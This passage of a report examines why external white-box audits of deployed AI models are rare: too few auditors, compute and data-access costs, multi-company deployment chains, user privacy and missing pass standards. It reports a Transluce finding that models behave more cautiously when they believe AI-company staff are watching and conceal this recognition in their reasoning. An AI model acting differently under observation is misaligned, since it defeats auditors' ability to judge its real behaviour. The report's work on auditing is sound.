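White-box audits after release are rare partly because too few people are qualified to do them. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes 24 person-months. Two projects of that size each year at five developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. But Apollo is examining only one kind of risk, and a full audit of a company would take many more people with a wider range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.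 Kalkar and colleagues would add people who know the setting in which customers use the system, such as a hospital or a benefits office. They note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

Chiodo also warns that an auditor who receives a million documents gets no more done than one who receives none, because auditors primarily need access to people. After release, the engineers who could explain an old training decision may have moved to another project or company.

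White-box work also needs more computing power than asking a model questions does. Fine-tuning every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight, its gradient and the running averages that guide training. For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to 16 terabytes, eight times what the weights alone take up. Lighter methods need far less, but few nonprofits could afford even those on the largest models. The auditor therefore has to borrow computers from the developer, which could otherwise use them to serve customers.

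Good test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted to test whether models could find serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, excluding the cost of running the test.

New models can overtake even a well-resourced audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and appeared on 19 May, seven weeks after the period it covered. By Cawley's figures, a model loses half its use in less time than that. METR responded by assessing the companies instead of individual models and planning to repeat the assessment periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls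 this "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model when it is released to the public. A periodic assessment doesn't have to be completed in time for a launch, though it may reveal less about any particular product.

Donations have let METR hire more researchers and staff, and Anthropic and Accenture have promised large investments. But training auditors takes longer than raising money, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) shows how small the teams still are. The shortage of auditors explains why they can't examine every released model in depth, but not why they haven't clearly done so for even one closed model. A team of six could manage a narrow white-box audit in a few months if a developer agreed.

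### Systems that no single company can open

Many people use AI through a chain of companies. Suppose a bank's customers talk to an assistant that a software company has built on another developer's model, which runs on a cloud company's computers. An auditor trying to explain one harmful answer might need something from all four companies.

| Company | What it typically controls | What it typically can't show an auditor |
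|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, training records | How the bank's customers use the assistant |
| Cloud company | Computers and some of the software that runs the model | Other companies' confidential data, without their permission |
| Software company | Instructions, filters and tools | Weights and training data |
| Bank | Complaints and what happened to customers | Weights, and perhaps the assistant's instructions |

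Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, about how a developer built the model, from downstream information, about its deployment and use. Often nobody collects downstream information, even when a developer runs its own product. They give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete figures on time, and later audits suffered. A request for a model's weights would probably meet more resistance than this request for ordinary records.

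Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to give upstream information to anyone auditing a deployed system. Each company would then receive the findings about its own part of the system, but not the other companies' secrets. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to share some information with companies that build on them, but this is far less than white-box access.

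For a white-box audit, the bank could also send complete transcripts to the developer, and the auditor could replay them there to recreate the activations. The weights would then never have to leave the developer's computers. But the bank would have to give its customers' conversations to another company, and the transcripts would need to include the software company's hidden instructions. A developer that runs its own chatbot on its own computers avoids most of these negotiations, so that chatbot would be much easier to audit.

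### Private conversations

Real conversations may contain medical details, business plans or facts about people who never agreed to use the system. Giving the auditor only the activations wouldn't protect this information, because some newer inspection tools translate activations into words. An auditor with a good enough tool might be able to read much of what the user wrote.

The developer could replace names and other identifying details before replaying a conversation, as OpenAI's researchers did when they built tests from old chats. Any such edit changes the activations, usually slightly, so the auditor would have to check that the model still behaved the same way. Asking users for permission is simpler, but people who are planning a crime or are in serious distress may be the least likely to agree.

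A better arrangement might be to run the auditor's tools inside the developer's systems and show a person only what the tools flag. If a probe flags 1% of 100,000 conversations, the auditor reads only those 1,000, in a secure room. The auditor needs to read them because most may be false alarms. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, offers a partial model. Kalkar and colleagues explain that researchers who request data under the Act must show that their access is necessary and proportionate, and that the Act contemplates "data vaults" in which they can work under restrictions.

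These safeguards could make privacy manageable for most consumer products. But they can't help when a business customer's contract forbids the developer from storing conversations, because there is nothing to replay. The auditor would have to ask the customer for its own copies.

### No agreed way to pass

A developer that accepts a white-box audit can't find out in advance what a pass would require. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and Kalkar and colleagues find no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying evaluators. This makes the legal risk worse, because the developer's reputation can suffer if the auditor finds a fault, but customers, insurers and courts wouldn't recognise a clean result.

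Setting a standard would involve checking auditors and their methods separately, because a skilled auditor may apply a probe perfectly even if it doesn't measure deception. Kalkar and colleagues borrow two ideas from forensic science. Forensic laboratories test their staff on simulated cases, sometimes mixed into ordinary work so that staff don't know which cases are real, and reviewers separately examine the scientific evidence for each method.

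The games with planted faults described earlier could serve both purposes. A developer could make altered copies of a model, hide a fault in each, and ask auditors to find them before they examine the real one. Even if the auditors find all ten faults in ten copies, their chance of finding any one such fault could still be as low as 74%, by the earlier formula for clean results. To show that the chance is at least 95%, they would need to find all of 59 planted faults, slightly more than the 56 altered models in AuditBench. They would also need copies without planted faults, to measure false alarms. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee a good audit.

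A standard would have to specify the test conditions. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. An auditor who tests a model through a staff account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

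Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their methods and required evidence before testing begins, and to report later exploratory findings separately. They would also let evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient. This option is valuable for white-box audits because a developer could no longer pass by withholding the activations from an important incident.

The institutions for auditing AI are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which the state can choose up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. These efforts could fairly soon settle who is qualified to audit and how to write a report. Setting a pass mark for a model's internals will take longer, because it depends on methods researchers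 are still testing.

### What changes when a model is released

Some of these obstacles are about the same on either side of a release.

| Obstacle | After release |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights | About the same while the model remains valuable |
| Auditors' dependence on developers | About the same |
| Missing standards | About the same |
| Shortage of auditors | Somewhat worse, because new models compete for their time |
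| Lawsuits and lost revenue | Worse, because the model has customers |
| Divided control | Worse, because other companies have built on the model |
| Users' privacy | New, except where staff or early testers already used the model |
| Secrecy about an unreleased product | Much less |
| Pressure to meet a launch date | Gone for that model |

Before release, a developer may not want outsiders to know that a model exists, what it can do or when it will go on sale. Most of that is public afterwards. Anthropic still regards details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, but rivals can at least test the finished model. Auditors also have time to follow up a puzzling result. But they have lost the influence a launch date gave them, and the developer may feel no urgency about answering their questions.

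White-box audits are also rare before release, so release can't be the main reason they are rare afterwards. Of the pre-release engagements, only Goodfire's clearly involved a model's internals. Fear of leaks, dependence on the developer's permission and the lack of a standard discourage deep access at any stage. Outsiders also customarily focus their effort on launches, when developers publish the results in the system card. Developers have no equally established occasion to report what outsiders find inside a model six months after release.

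The obstacles are probably smallest for a model that a developer has just replaced in its own chatbot. The model's secrets are worth less now, the developer would lose little revenue by withdrawing it, and the developer has both its weights and users' conversations with it. The developer could still be sued over harm the model had already caused, so it might prefer not to find out about that harm.
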